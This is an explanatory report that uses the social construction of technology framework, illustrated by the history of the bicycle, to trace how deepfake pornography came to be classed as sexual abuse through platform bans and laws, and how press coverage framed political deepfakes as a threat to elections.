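# How face-swapping, voice cloning and image generation came to be treated as harms or as legitimate tools

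## What does it mean for a technology to be settled as a harm or as a tool?

Face-swapping, voice cloning and image generation are AI capabilities that spread from research laboratories to the general public after 2017. Face-swapping software replaces one person's face in a video with another's. Voice cloning produces speech in a particular person's voice from recordings of them. Image generation turns a written description into a picture. Early on, hobbyists saw these capabilities as a craft, film and software companies saw them as possible products, and many journalists and legislators saw them as a means of abuse, fraud or theft.

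Some of that disagreement has ended. Hardly anyone now defends making a fake pornographic video of a woman without her consent, and few people object when a patient who is losing their speech keeps a synthetic copy of their voice. Other uses are still in dispute, such as image models that companies trained on illustrators' work without asking them. Some uses are harmful and others are not, but that alone does not explain why people drew the line where they did, why it took them years, or why some harms led to bans on software and others only to a label on the finished picture. Sociologists have studied similar questions since the 1980s, mostly about simpler technologies than AI, and their best-known example is the bicycle.

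### How the bicycle became safe

The social construction of technology (SCOT) approach explains what a technology becomes by the meanings that groups of people give it. *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, by the sociologists Pinch and Bijker (1984), sets out the approach with the history of the bicycle as its main example. It argues against telling such histories as a straight line from the crude early machine to the finished modern one, with other designs treated as laughable failures. Nobody in the 1880s could see which designs would lead to the modern bicycle. Some of the supposed failures went into commercial production, while Lawson's Bicyclette, which features prominently in the straight-line history, failed commercially.

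Their account centres on the high-wheeled Ordinary, later nicknamed the penny-farthing. Its riders were "young men of means and nerve", and they rode it mainly for sport. The pedals turned the front wheel directly, so at a given pedalling rate the only way to go faster was to make the wheel bigger. A 40-inch wheel covers about 3.2 metres per turn, and a 56-inch wheel about 4.5. Makers therefore built bigger wheels for these riders, and as late as 1892 a buyer could get a Rudge Ordinary with a 56-inch front wheel.

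Women and elderly men saw the high-wheeler as unsafe. The rider sat almost directly over the centre of the front wheel, so a brick in the road could stop the wheel and throw the rider over the handlebars. Makers who took this to be the main problem lowered the front wheel, moved the saddle back and sloped the front fork. Their work produced the Xtraordinary in 1878 and Lawson's Bicyclette in 1879. Pinch and Bijker conclude that the high-wheeler was really two machines, a macho one that led to higher wheels and an unsafe one that led to lower wheels. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research*, a later summary of the approach, adds that young men saw a machine for impressing a lady, while women saw one that caught their skirts and threw them off.

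In SCOT, a relevant social group is a set of people who share one meaning of a technology. It may be an organisation, such as an army or a company, or individuals who have never met. Its members need not be users. Villagers who threw stones at cyclists and pushed sticks into their wheels had a definite idea of what a bicycle was, so Pinch and Bijker count these "anti-cyclists" as a relevant group. Pinch and Bijker also divide groups that seem uniform. Custom kept women off the high-wheeler and on tricycles, so "cyclists" was too broad a category to explain what manufacturers did next.

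Interpretive flexibility means that different groups see the same technology as different things. For Pinch and Bijker this is more than a difference of opinion, because the rival meanings led designers to build different machines. Their other example is the air tyre, which came some ten years after the Bicyclette. Dunlop and other advocates offered it as a cure for vibration, which was bad on the new low-wheeled bicycles. Sporting cyclists on high-wheelers did not see vibration as a problem. The public found the tyre funny, and most engineers thought it a monstrosity that would make low bicycles slip sideways in the mud even more than they already did.

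### How the argument ends

A technology reaches closure when argument over what it is dies down and one meaning prevails. Pinch and Bijker describe two ways this happens.

Rhetorical closure happens when a group comes to believe that a problem is solved, whether or not it is. Pinch and Bijker's example from cycling is an advertisement that promised "almost absolute safety" on the Facile, a high-wheeled bicycle somewhat lower than usual, at 40 or 42 inches. Engineers at the time knew that a machine of that height, with the rider so far forward, was still dangerous. The advertisement was an attempt at closure, but Pinch and Bijker do not show that it succeeded. They have better evidence from physics. In 1967 Robert Dicke reported that the Sun was slightly flattened, which threatened the standard explanation of Mercury's orbit. A rival measurement then contradicted his, and physicists cited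 it whenever the question came up again, without examining its loopholes. Pinch and Bijker add that such knockdown arguments tend to persuade the wider community more than the few specialists closest to the dispute. This is relevant when legislators and newspaper readers judge software that most of them have never run.

A dispute can also end through redefinition of the problem, when people accept a technology as the solution to a different problem. The air tyre's promoters offered it as a way to reduce vibration, which sporting cyclists were never persuaded mattered. When it was put on a racing bicycle, spectators laughed derisively until it outpaced every rival. Soon handicappers had to give high-wheelers a considerable start against low machines on air tyres, and before long no serious racer would compete on anything else. For racers and the public, the tyre's speed ended the argument.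 The engineers took longer, and Pinch and Bijker leave their conversion for another occasion. This outcome was not inevitable, since a critic could have replied that speed is not the most important thing about a bicycle, or that a race track is a poor test of an ordinary road.

Pinch and Bijker wrote that they had looked at only two closure mechanisms and that "others must be researched". They also guessed that redefinition would work better in technology than in science, because technology has more groups to satisfy and no single group of experts whose agreement is enough.

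Stabilization follows closure, as the winning meaning gradually spreads into names, rules, products and habits. Pinch and Bijker treat the invention of the safety bicycle as a process that ran from 1879 to 1898. At the start people saw a jumble of two- and three-wheeled machines. By the end the words "safety bicycle" were enough to convey low wheels, a rear chain drive, a diamond frame and air tyres. Prell (2009), in *Rethinking the Social Construction of Technology through 'Following the Actors'*, separates closure from stabilization more sharply than the original paper does. For Prell, closure happens between groups, as rival interpretations fall away, while stabilization is a matter of degree within each group and can proceed at different speeds in different groups. One group can dominate the process and impose its definition on the others, so closure does not require everyone to agree.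 Prell also notes the standing criticism that SCOT gives too little weight to class, institutions and economic power, which matters when comparing outcomes.

### From an object to a capability

The bicycle story is almost entirely about design. People objected to a machine, makers altered it, and the objections stopped. A later restatement, *The Social Construction of Technology*, says the process ends when the artefact no longer poses a problem to any relevant group, its design stops changing, and it settles into its final form. That cannot be right for face-swapping, because the models kept improving after most people had made up their minds about fake pornography, and presumably will continue to. If anything settles in such a case, it is the classification, meaning the answer to what kind of thing the technology is and what anyone ought to do about it.

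Extending the method to classifications is a fairly small step. Pinch and Bijker already allowed that the solution to a problem could be judicial or moral as well as technical; one solution to the trouble women had riding high-wheeled bicycles was for people to accept women wearing trousers. *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (Bijker and Law 1992) has chapters on the making of "steel" as a category and on how the US Atomic Energy Commission defined radioactive waste. In both, much of the dispute is about what a word should cover. The book's general argument that technologies "might have been otherwise" can also be applied to classifications.

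A more serious difference is that one bicycle could please everybody who mattered. As *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* retells the story, low wheels and air tyres solved the safety problem for women and elderly men, and the same air tyres solved the speed problem for racers, so a single object answered three groups at once. No version of a face-swapping program can do the same for a man who wants a pornographic video of a colleague and for the colleague. The likely result is a split outcome, in which some uses of one capability end up as harms and others as legitimate. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports a pattern of this kind: sexual deepfakes and scam advertisements proliferated while political deepfakes stayed more limited, and neither technical nor social constraints alone account for the difference. (A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, video or audio recording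 that falsely shows a real person.)

People who argue about "deepfake technology" often confuse capabilities, uses and tools. A capability is what a model can do, a use is what somebody does with that capability, and a tool is a product that somebody builds or offers for that use.

*Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) draws on eleven interviews with the developers, moderators and users of a face-swapping program. The program's capability, replacing one face with another, is shared by every program that descends from the same algorithm. Its uses range from art and political satire to pornography of people who never consented. The tool is this particular program, with its public code, its help forum, and its leaders' stated refusal to support unethical uses. One interviewee pointed out that some rival apps run on a company's server,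 where the company can filter out nude pictures before processing them. The capability is much the same, but running the tool on a server gives its maker a control that the makers of freely downloadable code do not have.

The distinction also helps to locate the source of a harm. Another interviewee described an app, built on the original face-swapping algorithm, whose developer had hidden a program in it that mined cryptocurrency on the user's computer. The app would have harmed even someone who used it only for harmless jokes, so the fault lay in the tool. When someone makes a pornographic fake using a program without hidden code, the fault lies in the use. Widder and colleagues treat this as a continuum, from harms that come from how a system is built to harms that come from how people use it. They found that open development exposes the first kind to scrutiny but lets the second spread.

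Legislators can write a rule against a capability, a tool or a use. They can restrict who may train and publish the underlying models, forbid a company to offer a particular app, or punish the person who makes or posts a particular video. Each choice catches different people and rests on a different view of where the wrong lies. Ordinary social media users seem to reason in a similar way. *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This* (2026), an interview study with 20 people from the decentralized social networks Mastodon and Bluesky, sorts their judgements of generative AI by technology, integration and use, which correspond roughly to capability, tool and use. The interview scenarios varied mainly the use, and the other two dimensions emerged as important during the study. With so few volunteers and invented scenarios, this evidence is suggestive at most, but it makes it less likely that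 only lawyers draw the distinction.

The social construction of technology (SCOT) approach borrowed a rule of symmetry from the sociology of science, under which accepted and rejected beliefs are explained by the same kinds of causes. Applied here, the rule means that the success of dubbing software needs explaining as much as the disgrace of fake pornography. Usefulness or harm cannot be the whole explanation in either case, since many harmful things are legal and some useful things are illegal. This approach does not imply that the injuries are imaginary.

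### Four signs of closure

One could tell whether the argument over the safety bicycle had closed by looking at what shops were selling. A capability such as voice cloning may not be sold as a distinct product, or may be built into many, so closure has to be judged in other ways. Four signs seem useful: a shared name, platform rules, law, and an end to argument about whether to act. This test is the report's own, though some of the reasoning behind it comes from Pinch and Bijker. Someone who weighed the signs differently could reasonably date a given closure a year or two earlier or later.

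The idea of a shared name as a sign of settlement comes from Pinch and Bijker's work on the bicycle. They suggest counting the definitions and explanations people attach to a thing when they mention it, since these fall away as the thing stabilizes. They warn that the count also depends on whether the statement appears in, for example, a research paper, a patent or a handbook. Prell likewise treats simpler names as an indicator. But people can use the same word without agreeing on what it covers. According to *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026), "deepfake" first meant pornographic impersonations made with deep learning and without consent, then widened to include synthetic audio, text and images of many sorts, some of them harmless. *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (2025) argues that unless it is clear what the word covers, nobody can properly separate the applications that should be prohibited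 from those that should be supported. The popularity of "deepfake" is therefore weak evidence of closure. Narrower terms are better evidence. "Non-consensual intimate imagery", for sexual or nude images of a person that someone makes or shares without consent, already contains a judgement, and so in its way does "digital replica", the usual term in contracts for a synthetic copy of a real person's face or voice.

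Platform rules appear sooner than statutes, and whoever writes one has to decide what to treat as harmful. The discussion site Reddit closed the forum where an anonymous user had posted the first widely available face-swapping algorithm, under a policy against "involuntary pornography". That policy prohibits a use of the technology, not the technology itself. Hobbyists also make their own rules. In the project that Widder and colleagues studied, merely discussing sexual content in the chat room was grounds for an immediate ban. Such rules are an imperfect sign that a technology's status is settled, because a company can drop a rule as fast as it adopted it, or keep the rule and not enforce it.

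Law is slower and harder to undo, which makes it stronger evidence, but it still matters what the law has settled. *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* notes that the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk, places deepfakes under "transparency" risk. The Act thus treats deepfakes as something their makers should disclose, not as wrong in themselves, and leaves the question of which ones are wrong to other laws.

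The end of argument about whether to act is the hardest sign to observe, because it means noticing that people have stopped saying something. Argument about how to act can go on for decades afterwards. A question can also be settled without unanimity. Manufacturers were still selling bicycles with sprung frames to reduce vibration in 1896, when the air tyre had all but won. A technology is settled as a harm, by this sign, when no influential group still maintains that nothing should be done, and as a legitimate tool when nobody with influence is still trying to get the use stopped. The other three signs also apply to both harms and tools. A shared name can be a product category, a platform's rules can permit something on conditions, and a statute can license as well as forbid.

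Closure need not be permanent. On Prell's account of the original theory, people rarely reopen the meaning of an artefact once the argument has closed. Later work in the SCOT tradition added the idea of temporary closure, a settlement that holds for a time and then gives way. Bijker and Law give an example of how abruptly this can happen, though they use it to make a different point. Drivers in Oakland, California, took the Nimitz Highway for granted until part of it collapsed in the earthquake of October 1989. The public learned only afterwards that engineers had worried about the structure and that the authorities had put off reinforcing it for lack of money. A cheaper or more convincing version of a capability, or a single notorious case, could upset a settled classification in a similar way. A temporary closure looks the same as a lasting one at first, which is a reason to treat any recent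 settlement in AI as provisional.

### The groups in the argument

The same four groups appear in all three cases, each with its own frame, a description of the technology that defines what the problem is, whom it affects and what should be done about it. Hobbyists want to keep making things and sharing code, and those Widder and colleagues interviewed tended to see the software as neutral and its spread as inevitable. Platforms want the users and traffic that new kinds of content bring, without scandal or legal liability. Journalists need a danger that readers can grasp in a headline, and the danger they choose often sets the frame for other people's arguments. Legislators have to define a wrong precisely enough for a court to apply the definition, and they want voters to see that they have acted.

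Like "cyclists", these groups are not uniform. The hobbyists who ran the project's chat room used code closely related to that of the hobbyists who posted pornography of celebrities, but had written their rules to keep them out. The people whose faces, voices or pictures the software copies also take part in the argument, sometimes through a union or a lawsuit. With face-swapping, the first of these people were women, and they had no say in the forum where the word "deepfake" began.

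## How did face-swapping come to be classed as sexual abuse?

The word "deepfake" comes from the username "deepfakes", which belonged to an anonymous programmer who began posting pornographic videos on Reddit in the autumn of 2017. He had replaced the performers' faces with those of famous actresses and singers. According to Vice's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018), he posted the videos on r/CelebFakes, a forum whose members had spent years pasting celebrities' faces onto pornographic pictures with Photoshop. A second forum, r/deepfakes, soon followed. Vice says his fans founded it, while Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019) say in *The State of Deepfakes* that he opened it himself on 2 November 2017.

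The wider public heard of the videos through Samantha Cole, a reporter for Motherboard, Vice's science and technology outlet. On 11 December Cole (2017), in *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We're All F**ked*, described a clip that seemed to show Gal Gadot, the star of *Wonder Woman*, in a pornographic scene. It would not have fooled anyone who looked closely, since a box sometimes appeared around the face and the mouth did not quite match the words. Cole was alarmed by how little its maker had needed. He told her that he was a programmer with an interest in machine learning, not a professional researcher. He had used TensorFlow, Google's free software library, and pictures from image searches, stock photographs and YouTube.

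The method uses a kind of neural network called an autoencoder. Its first half, the encoder, squeezes a picture of a face into a short list of numbers, and its second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the picture from them. *Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (Pu, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2021) describes how FaceSwap, an open-source program from 2017, trains two autoencoders that share one encoder but have separate decoders. Training adjusts the shared encoder E, the actress's decoder D₁ and the performer's decoder D₂ until D₁(E(a)) closely matches every photograph a of the actress, and D₂(E(p)) closely matches every frame p of the performer. Because both people share the encoder, its output comes to represent expression and pose, while each decoder supplies one person's looks. To make the swap, the program encodes a frame of the performer and rebuilds it with the actress's decoder, as D₁(E(p)).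 This gives the actress's face with the performer's expression and pose, which the program pastes back into the frame. "Deepfakes" told Cole that he also distorted the actress's photographs during training, so that the network treated anyone else's face as another distorted picture of her.

Face-swapping required hundreds of photographs of the target, which were easy to find for film stars, and this partly explains who the first targets were. It also required programming skill until January 2018, when a user called "deepfakeapp" released FakeApp, a Windows program that did the whole job without coding. A short clip still took eight to twelve hours of processing, according to the magazine Dazed. The forum had about 17,000 followers in late January, by the count in Zeus News' *FYI*, and nearly 90,000 on 7 February. FakeApp and heavy press coverage arrived at about the same time, so it is hard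 to tell which brought in more people.

### A hobby, a joke or an abuse

The people making the videos saw their work as a technical hobby. "Deepfakes" told Cole that any technology can serve bad motives, and that he saw nothing wrong with more ordinary people taking up machine learning research. He compared his work to *Furious 7*, which recreated the actor Paul Walker after his death, and thought the main difference was that now anyone could do it. In an interview with The Register, carried by Zeus News, FakeApp's developer admired a user's version of the young Princess Leia that almost matched the one in *Rogue One*. A forum member quoted in Dazed said, "We are painting with revolutionary, experimental technology."

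Other members made joke clips, which are funny only if the viewer knows they are fake. Somebody gave Hillary Clinton Donald Trump's face. Others put Nicolas Cage into films he had never appeared in, and The Week's *Deepfakes* mentions the Cage clips as a sign that the forum was not all pornography.

The best defence of the pornography was that it was openly fake. "If they're clearly fake, what's the problem?" asked one Reddit user in DW's *Reddit bans "deepfake" porn* (2018). The r/deepfakes forum was named after its fakes, so few visitors can have mistaken a video for a real recording. If the wrong lay in deceiving viewers, openly labelled fakes were not wrong. Many early warnings, including the fear that fake videos would swing elections, were about deception, so they gave no reason to object to most of what people posted on r/deepfakes.

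Women who had worked in pornography gave a better reason in Cole's first article. Grace Evangeline, a performer, said that she and her colleagues were used to websites taking their work without permission, but that she had never seen anything like this. "Creating fake sex scenes of celebrities takes away their consent," she told Cole. Alia Janine, who had retired after 15 years in the industry, saw a lack of respect for both the actresses and the performers whose bodies the videos used. Her point about the performers has had less influence. Gockel (2024), in *The Current State of Pornographic Deepfakes*, still treats as an open question whether the person who supplies the body is a victim too.

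The forum's rules forbade using the faces of people who were not celebrities, as Naked Security's *Deepfake porn videos banned by Reddit, Twitter, Pornhub* reported, and on the forum's last morning the moderators announced that they would ban videos with the faces of minors. The rule about private people implied that such a video could hurt the person in it, but that a famous woman had to put up with it. Gockel cites posts from users who still asked how to make a video of an ex-girlfriend or of a girl at their school.

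In *Reading out of context*, Popova is more willing than most scholars to consider sexual deepfakes from the makers' side. Popova compares them with other sexual ways audiences engage with celebrities, and asks how far the makers intended them for a small community rather than the general public. Some makers may well have intended that, but r/deepfakes was open to anyone, and by mid-2019 the four largest specialist sites that Ajder and colleagues could measure had recorded 134 million views.

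### The bans of early 2018

Five companies acted against the videos within two weeks. The first was Discord, a chat service, which on Friday 26 January shut down a chat group called "deepfakes" where about 150 users had been online earlier that day. Sophos News (2018) reported that Discord acted after a Business Insider reporter contacted the company. Discord said the group had broken its rule against non-consensual pornography, according to Business Insider's *Discord just shut down a chat group dedicated to sharing porn videos*. Gfycat, a host for short looping clips that many forum members used, had no such rule, so it relied on a general clause against "objectionable" content, according to Gizmodo's *The Purge of AI-Assisted Fake Porn Has Begun*.

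Pornhub told Motherboard on Tuesday 6 February that it regarded deepfakes as non-consensual and would remove them. Twitter, which had a rule against sharing intimate images without the subject's consent, suspended the account @mydeepfakes within hours of Vice asking about it. Reddit, where deepfakes had started, did not answer Motherboard's repeated requests, and The Next Web's *Twitter, Pornhub and other platforms ban AI-generated celebrity porn* (2018) reported that it had not yet banned them. Reddit closed r/deepfakes at about 1 p.m. on Wednesday 7 February.

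Reddit changed an existing rule rather than writing a new one about AI. A single rule had covered both involuntary pornography and sexual content involving minors. That day Reddit split it in two and added the words "including depictions that have been faked" to the half on involuntary pornography. The original rule was written with real photographs in mind. Reddit had announced it three years earlier, in February 2015, partly in response to the theft and posting of hundreds of private celebrity pictures in 2014, as Swinburne University's *Reddit tackles 'revenge porn' and celebrity nudes* (2015) explains.

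Extending the rule to face-swaps needed a justification, which Reddit never spelled out. Unlike a stolen photograph, a face-swap exposes nothing private, because the body belongs to somebody else. American law had run into the same difficulty. In Stanford CIS's *Reddit bans ‘deepfakes,’ pornography using the faces of celebrities*, the law professor Danielle Citron says that the videos fell "through the cracks" and raised free speech problems "because it's not their real body". Reddit's new wording avoids the difficulty by basing the offence on permission. It covers a sexual depiction apparently made or posted without the agreement of the person in it, whether or not it is real or fools anybody. Evangeline had said more or less the same in December.

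The argument had moved from deception to permission. A similar shift had helped the promoters of the air tyre, but this one hurt the promoters of face-swapping, who had a fair answer on deception and hardly any on permission.

The videos could instead have been classed as copyright infringement. Charles Duan of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Motherboard that the makers of the original pornographic films had a good copyright claim against anyone who altered and uploaded them, but that the women whose faces appeared did not, which he found odd. If the platforms had treated the videos mainly as piracy, they could have taken down many of the same clips, but the injured party would have been a film company. Under that classification, someone who bought the rights to the footage before swapping the faces would have done nothing wrong.

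Reddit banned pornographic fakes, however they were made, but did not ban face-swapping itself. It shut r/CelebFakes and r/YouTubeFakes, where people had shared Photoshopped fakes for years before anyone used AI. It left up r/SFWdeepfakes and r/videofakes, which carried no pornography, and even r/FakeApp, a forum named after the software. The non-sexual forums lasted, and Pu and colleagues gathered 1,491 links from two of them in early 2020. In January of that year, with a presidential election approaching, Reddit banned misleading impersonation, but Sophos reassured readers in *Reddit bans ‘impersonation,’ but satire and parody are still OK* that the Nicolas Cage clips were safe.

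Press attention probably explains why the bans came when they did. One Reddit user said that the site had acted "because of the attention on deepfakes and not their own morals", and much of the record supports this. Discord and Twitter acted after reporters contacted them, and Reddit acted last, after four others. Reddit had also tolerated the Photoshop forums for three years under a rule that could arguably have covered them. But press attention does not explain what the bans covered, because a company that only wanted to avoid embarrassment could have banned everything with the word "deepfake" in it.

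Enforcement lagged well behind the announcements. *Pornhub promised to ban 'deepfakes' videos. And it failed miserably* (The Next Web, 2018) reported that a search for "deepfake" on Pornhub still turned up more than 70 deepfakes in April 2018. Makers could also move to specialist sites. The earliest deepfake pornography site that Ajder and colleagues found dates from February 2018, the month of the Reddit ban.

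### What the hobbyists said in their defence

Closing the forum did not affect the program that "deepfakes" wrote, which had passed to volunteers on GitHub, a site where programmers share and improve software. By July 2019 the more popular of two leading face-swapping projects there had about 20,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark. The makers deliberately moved to places with little moderation, which let them keep producing pornography after the bans. Widder and colleagues cite earlier research on posts from Reddit and GitHub that found a tension between moderation and the open-source ethos. Their own interviews, all with men from a single project, show how contributors see that tension.

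The project was not typical. Widder and colleagues chose it because its members were unusually willing to discuss ethics, and they recruited participants through a message that its leaders helped write. The project banned all sexual content, including consensual pornography. One leader had no objection to pornography itself, but said he could not tell whether a man asking for help had in mind his wife or the neighbour's 12-year-old daughter, and would not spend time finding out. Since the software was free to download, the ban amounted to a refusal to help. "Best we can do is say, we refuse to support you," another leader said.

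These rules came partly from the bans. Before the leaders published their statement on ethical use, Google had dropped the project from its search results, GitHub had put it behind a login page and Discord had banned some of its members, all because of press reports linking it with non-consensual pornography. GitHub removed the login page on condition that the project adopt a code of conduct. The leaders thought this unfair, because a rival project linked directly to a pornographic site and apparently faced no such restrictions. Still, within a few years hobbyists were enforcing the companies' classification on each other. Some also stopped using the word "deepfake" for their own work and preferred "synthetic media".

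The project's leaders continued to defend the software itself, partly by pointing to its licence, the GNU General Public License. It follows a principle of the free software movement known as Freedom 0, that anyone may run a program for any purpose, and it requires any altered version that somebody distributes to carry the same terms. The leaders therefore said that they could not forbid pornographic use. They were right about what the licence says, but as Widder and colleagues point out, they had chosen it themselves when they rewrote the code. Changing it now would need the agreement of many anonymous contributors. However, the licence did not oblige anyone to answer questions or run a chat room, and it did not prevent the leaders from building in a filter against nudity.

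They rejected a filter because any programmer could delete it, and because users might then move to a fork, a separately developed copy, that had no ethical rules. That worry is reasonable, since users do move to forks. DeepFaceLab began as a fork of FaceSwap, and Pu and colleagues found that it had produced 94% of the 241 YouTube deepfakes whose method they could identify. But DeepFaceLab's makers advertised better results, and nothing in the data suggests that people switched to escape a rule. One man Widder and colleagues interviewed thought a filter would stop many users anyway, because people who want this kind of pornography tend not to care how the program works.

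Another defence was that the software is only a tool. One contributor said that nobody blames the makers of paint for an offensive painting, and several compared the program to Photoshop. Reddit had in effect agreed, since it punished the same use whether people had made the picture with Photoshop or with AI, and it left FakeApp's forum alone. The comparison is therefore a much better defence of the program than of any particular video. Even for the program it does not quite work, because some of the same men argued that the software's difficulty kept out people with bad intentions. If so, making the program easier to use lets some of them in, and FakeApp's developer had made it easier on purpose.

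Vice followed the links from the admired parody videos of Tom Cruise to DeepFaceLab, the software used to make them, and found that the centre of non-consensual deepfake pornography was two clicks from the parodies. Gockel, who applies Pinch and Bijker's sociology of technology to deepfakes, adds that the people who develop and use the software for pornography are overwhelmingly men and the people they put into it are overwhelmingly women. Although this does not make the mathematics of an autoencoder sexist, anyone who learned face-swapping from the software's tutorials and forums learned it among people who mostly used it for pornography.

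The hobbyists also argued that it was too late. "This genie's out of the bottle," one said, and others pointed out that if their project closed, people would switch to a competitor. Their prediction about the code has held up, but it is a weaker excuse for any one contributor, because how many people make such videos, and how easily, still depends on what somebody builds and hosts. 404 Media reported that Mr. Deepfakes, the best-known site for this pornography, went offline in May 2025 after a service provider cut it off, and posted a notice that it would not return. Nobody knows how much of its audience went elsewhere. The project's leaders also acted as if their choices mattered, since they kept refusing to help with pornography. But one leader sometimes learned from crash reports that users were making it, and he chose to overlook this because the reports helped him improve the software.

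A few of the men thought more deepfakes would solve the problem, because people who saw many of them would stop trusting video. That may help against fake news, but it does nothing for a woman whose colleagues watch the video even though they know it is fake.

### The 96 per cent

By 2019 critics of the videos had a principle and a number of well-known examples, but little evidence of how common the videos were. Ajder and colleagues worked at Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold deepfake detection, and so had a commercial interest in the problem. They counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, up from 7,964 in December 2018, and found that 96% were pornographic. Every person they could identify in the pornography was a woman, while 61% of the people in YouTube deepfakes were men.

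They counted the videos between 1 June and 31 July 2019. For mainstream pornography, they searched for "deepfake" on the ten most visited sites and found 802 videos. They found specialist sites through Google searches and forum links, and these held 13,254 videos. The remaining 620 or so came from elsewhere. On YouTube, a keyword search returned too many videos that were merely about deepfakes, so they counted only videos from channels that largely or exclusively published deepfakes.

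Deeptrace's method favoured a high figure for pornography's share of deepfakes. It counted every video on the specialist sites, including some on two sites that may have involved no AI, but not a single comic face-swap on an otherwise ordinary YouTube channel. All its sources were in English. In February 2020, Pu and colleagues looked for non-sexual deepfakes and found 1,869 on YouTube and the Chinese site Bilibili, three times as many as the 2019 count implies. More than 800 of those came from Zao, a Chinese phone app that puts the user's own face into film scenes. Combined with the 14,056 pornographic videos counted in 2019, the newer number would lower the pornographic share to about 88%. That figure is rough, since the pornography had presumably grown too and neither team could see what people shared in private chats. Pornography was clearly the great majority of what anyone could find,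 but the 96% figure depends heavily on where Deeptrace looked.

Ajder and colleagues treated all of the pornography as non-consensual without checking each video, which is a fair assumption when the subjects are film stars and K-pop singers. Their finding that 99% of the women worked in entertainment is less reliable. They took names from the video titles and looked them up in Wikidata, a public database of notable people, where a private woman would rarely have an entry. The percentage also describes specialist video sites as they stood in mid-2019, before Zao and similar apps, although Widder and colleagues in 2022 and Gockel in 2024 still cited it as current.

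Private women were among the targets by then. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Fake-porn videos are being weaponized to harass and humiliate women* (2019) opens with a woman whose face somebody had put on a young performer's body, and reports that the makers took photographs of ordinary women from the web. In 2018 a fake pornographic video of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub spread on Facebook, Twitter and WhatsApp, and she received rape threats. Gockel notes that a celebrity can disown a fake fairly easily, while a little-known woman has a harder time proving that the video is not of her.

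Deeptrace's figure gave some weight to an earlier complaint. In Vice's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies* (2018), Cole had protested that the press looked for political hoaxes and overlooked the women harmed. When Deeptrace published its percentage, Vice used it to argue that deepfakes were still serving the purpose their inventor had designed them for, targeting women.

Legislators had begun to act in the same year. Much as Reddit had done, Virginia extended an existing ban on non-consensual pornography to include deepfakes, Tech Brew (2019) reported. California gave its residents the right to sue anyone who made a pornographic deepfake of them without consent, and passed a separate law on fakes of political candidates. Congress did not act until 2025, when it passed the Take It Down Act.

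Platforms have since added deepfakes to their rules. Discord's *Non-Consensual Adult Intimate Media Policy Explainer* (2024) lists deepfakes alongside hidden cameras and videos of sexual assault, and X, formerly Twitter, forbids sexual images of real adults that have been altered with AI or any other tool without their consent. In 2023, according to Hypertext, Reddit added an exception to the rule it had rewritten in 2018, allowing AI-generated sexual images as long as the people in them are fictional.

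## Why did the press expect deepfakes to disrupt elections, and what happened?

News coverage soon supported Samantha Cole's complaint that reporters cared more about political hoaxes than about the women in the videos. For *Conjecturing fearful futures* (2021), Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson read 387 English-language news stories about deepfakes from January 2018 to July 2019. In the first weeks, the stories were about the Reddit forum and its pornography app. Reporters then turned to a video that the director Jordan Peele made with BuzzFeed News, in which Barack Obama seemed to insult Donald Trump, and to later videos of Trump, Mark Zuckerberg and US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi. They returned to sexual images at the end of June 2019, when an app appeared that turned photographs of clothed women into nudes.

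Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson concentrated on politics and journalism and did not count the stories about pornography, but they note that the subject came up throughout, so the change was one of emphasis. Gosse and Burkell found reporters describing four problems in news articles: deepfakes were too easy to make and share, created false beliefs, undermined the political process, and included sexual content made without consent. Only the last is about the person in the video. Yadlin-Segal and Oppenheim (2021), in *Whose dystopia is it anyway?*, found a similar mixture in coverage around the world. Journalists described deepfakes as a threat to any shared sense of reality and as a way of harassing women, and worried that the line between real and fake was disappearing.

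### Disasters in detail

In those 18 months, journalists had hardly any political damage from deepfakes to report. Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson found that they imagined some instead, often very precisely, a habit the researchers call "conjectured specificity". The Times asked readers to imagine a fake recording of Trump authorising a nuclear strike on North Korea. The Irish Examiner suggested that deepfakes could make a story like Pizzagate, the false claim that a Washington pizzeria was the centre of a child sex ring, seem more credible.

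Several newsrooms made deepfakes themselves. Australia's ABC produced one of the prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, and the Mail on Sunday made the actress Emma Thompson appear to promote Brexit, which she opposed. The video of Pelosi, the closest thing to a real case, was ordinary footage that somebody had slowed down.

News that speculated so freely about worst cases used to be rare. The media scholar Motti Neiger, whose work Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson build on, studied 18 years of Israeli headlines and found that newspapers seldom published such stories because they were closer to science fiction than to reporting.

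The scenarios tended to make a case for journalism, on the reasoning that if people cannot tell a real video from a fake, and social media will spread either, someone trustworthy has to do the checking. The Washington Post urged news outlets to stress how carefully they vet video, and an article in The Atlantic expressed hope that "trusted validators", meaning newspapers and universities, would regain their authority. Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson conclude that deepfakes gave journalism, a profession that was losing power, a chance to reassert its value. They add that the academics who supplied many of the warnings also stood to raise their professional profiles.

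They read the stories without interviewing the reporters, so they can show how the frame helped journalism but not why anyone chose it. They also concede that much of the coverage dealt with the technology and its abuses, not with what journalists should do about them. Some of the speculation came from politicians. At a hearing in June 2019, Adam Schiff, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, described a foreign state faking a video of a candidate taking a bribe, and a reporter could repeat that without any professional motive. Still, the political frame suited newspapers better than the sexual one, because a newspaper can help deceived voters by checking a video but can't help the women in sexual deepfakes that way.

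### Do deepfakes deceive more than other lies?

Much of the alarm assumed that people believe video more readily than print. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) tested this in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*. They worked with industry partners and a professional actor to make deepfakes of invented political scandals, then compared them with false stories in text and audio. The videos convinced more than 40% of a representative sample of Americans, but headlines and audio recordings did about as well, according to *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, an account from Lucas's university, WashU. The videos also made people think worse of their target, about as much as other fake news or a negative campaign ad did.

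The experiment's 40 per cent deception rate is good reason to worry about political lies, but the experiment gives little reason to worry more about them when they come as video. It also cannot show how many votes would change. Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025) write in *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate* that there is still little evidence on how common or persuasive political deepfakes are.

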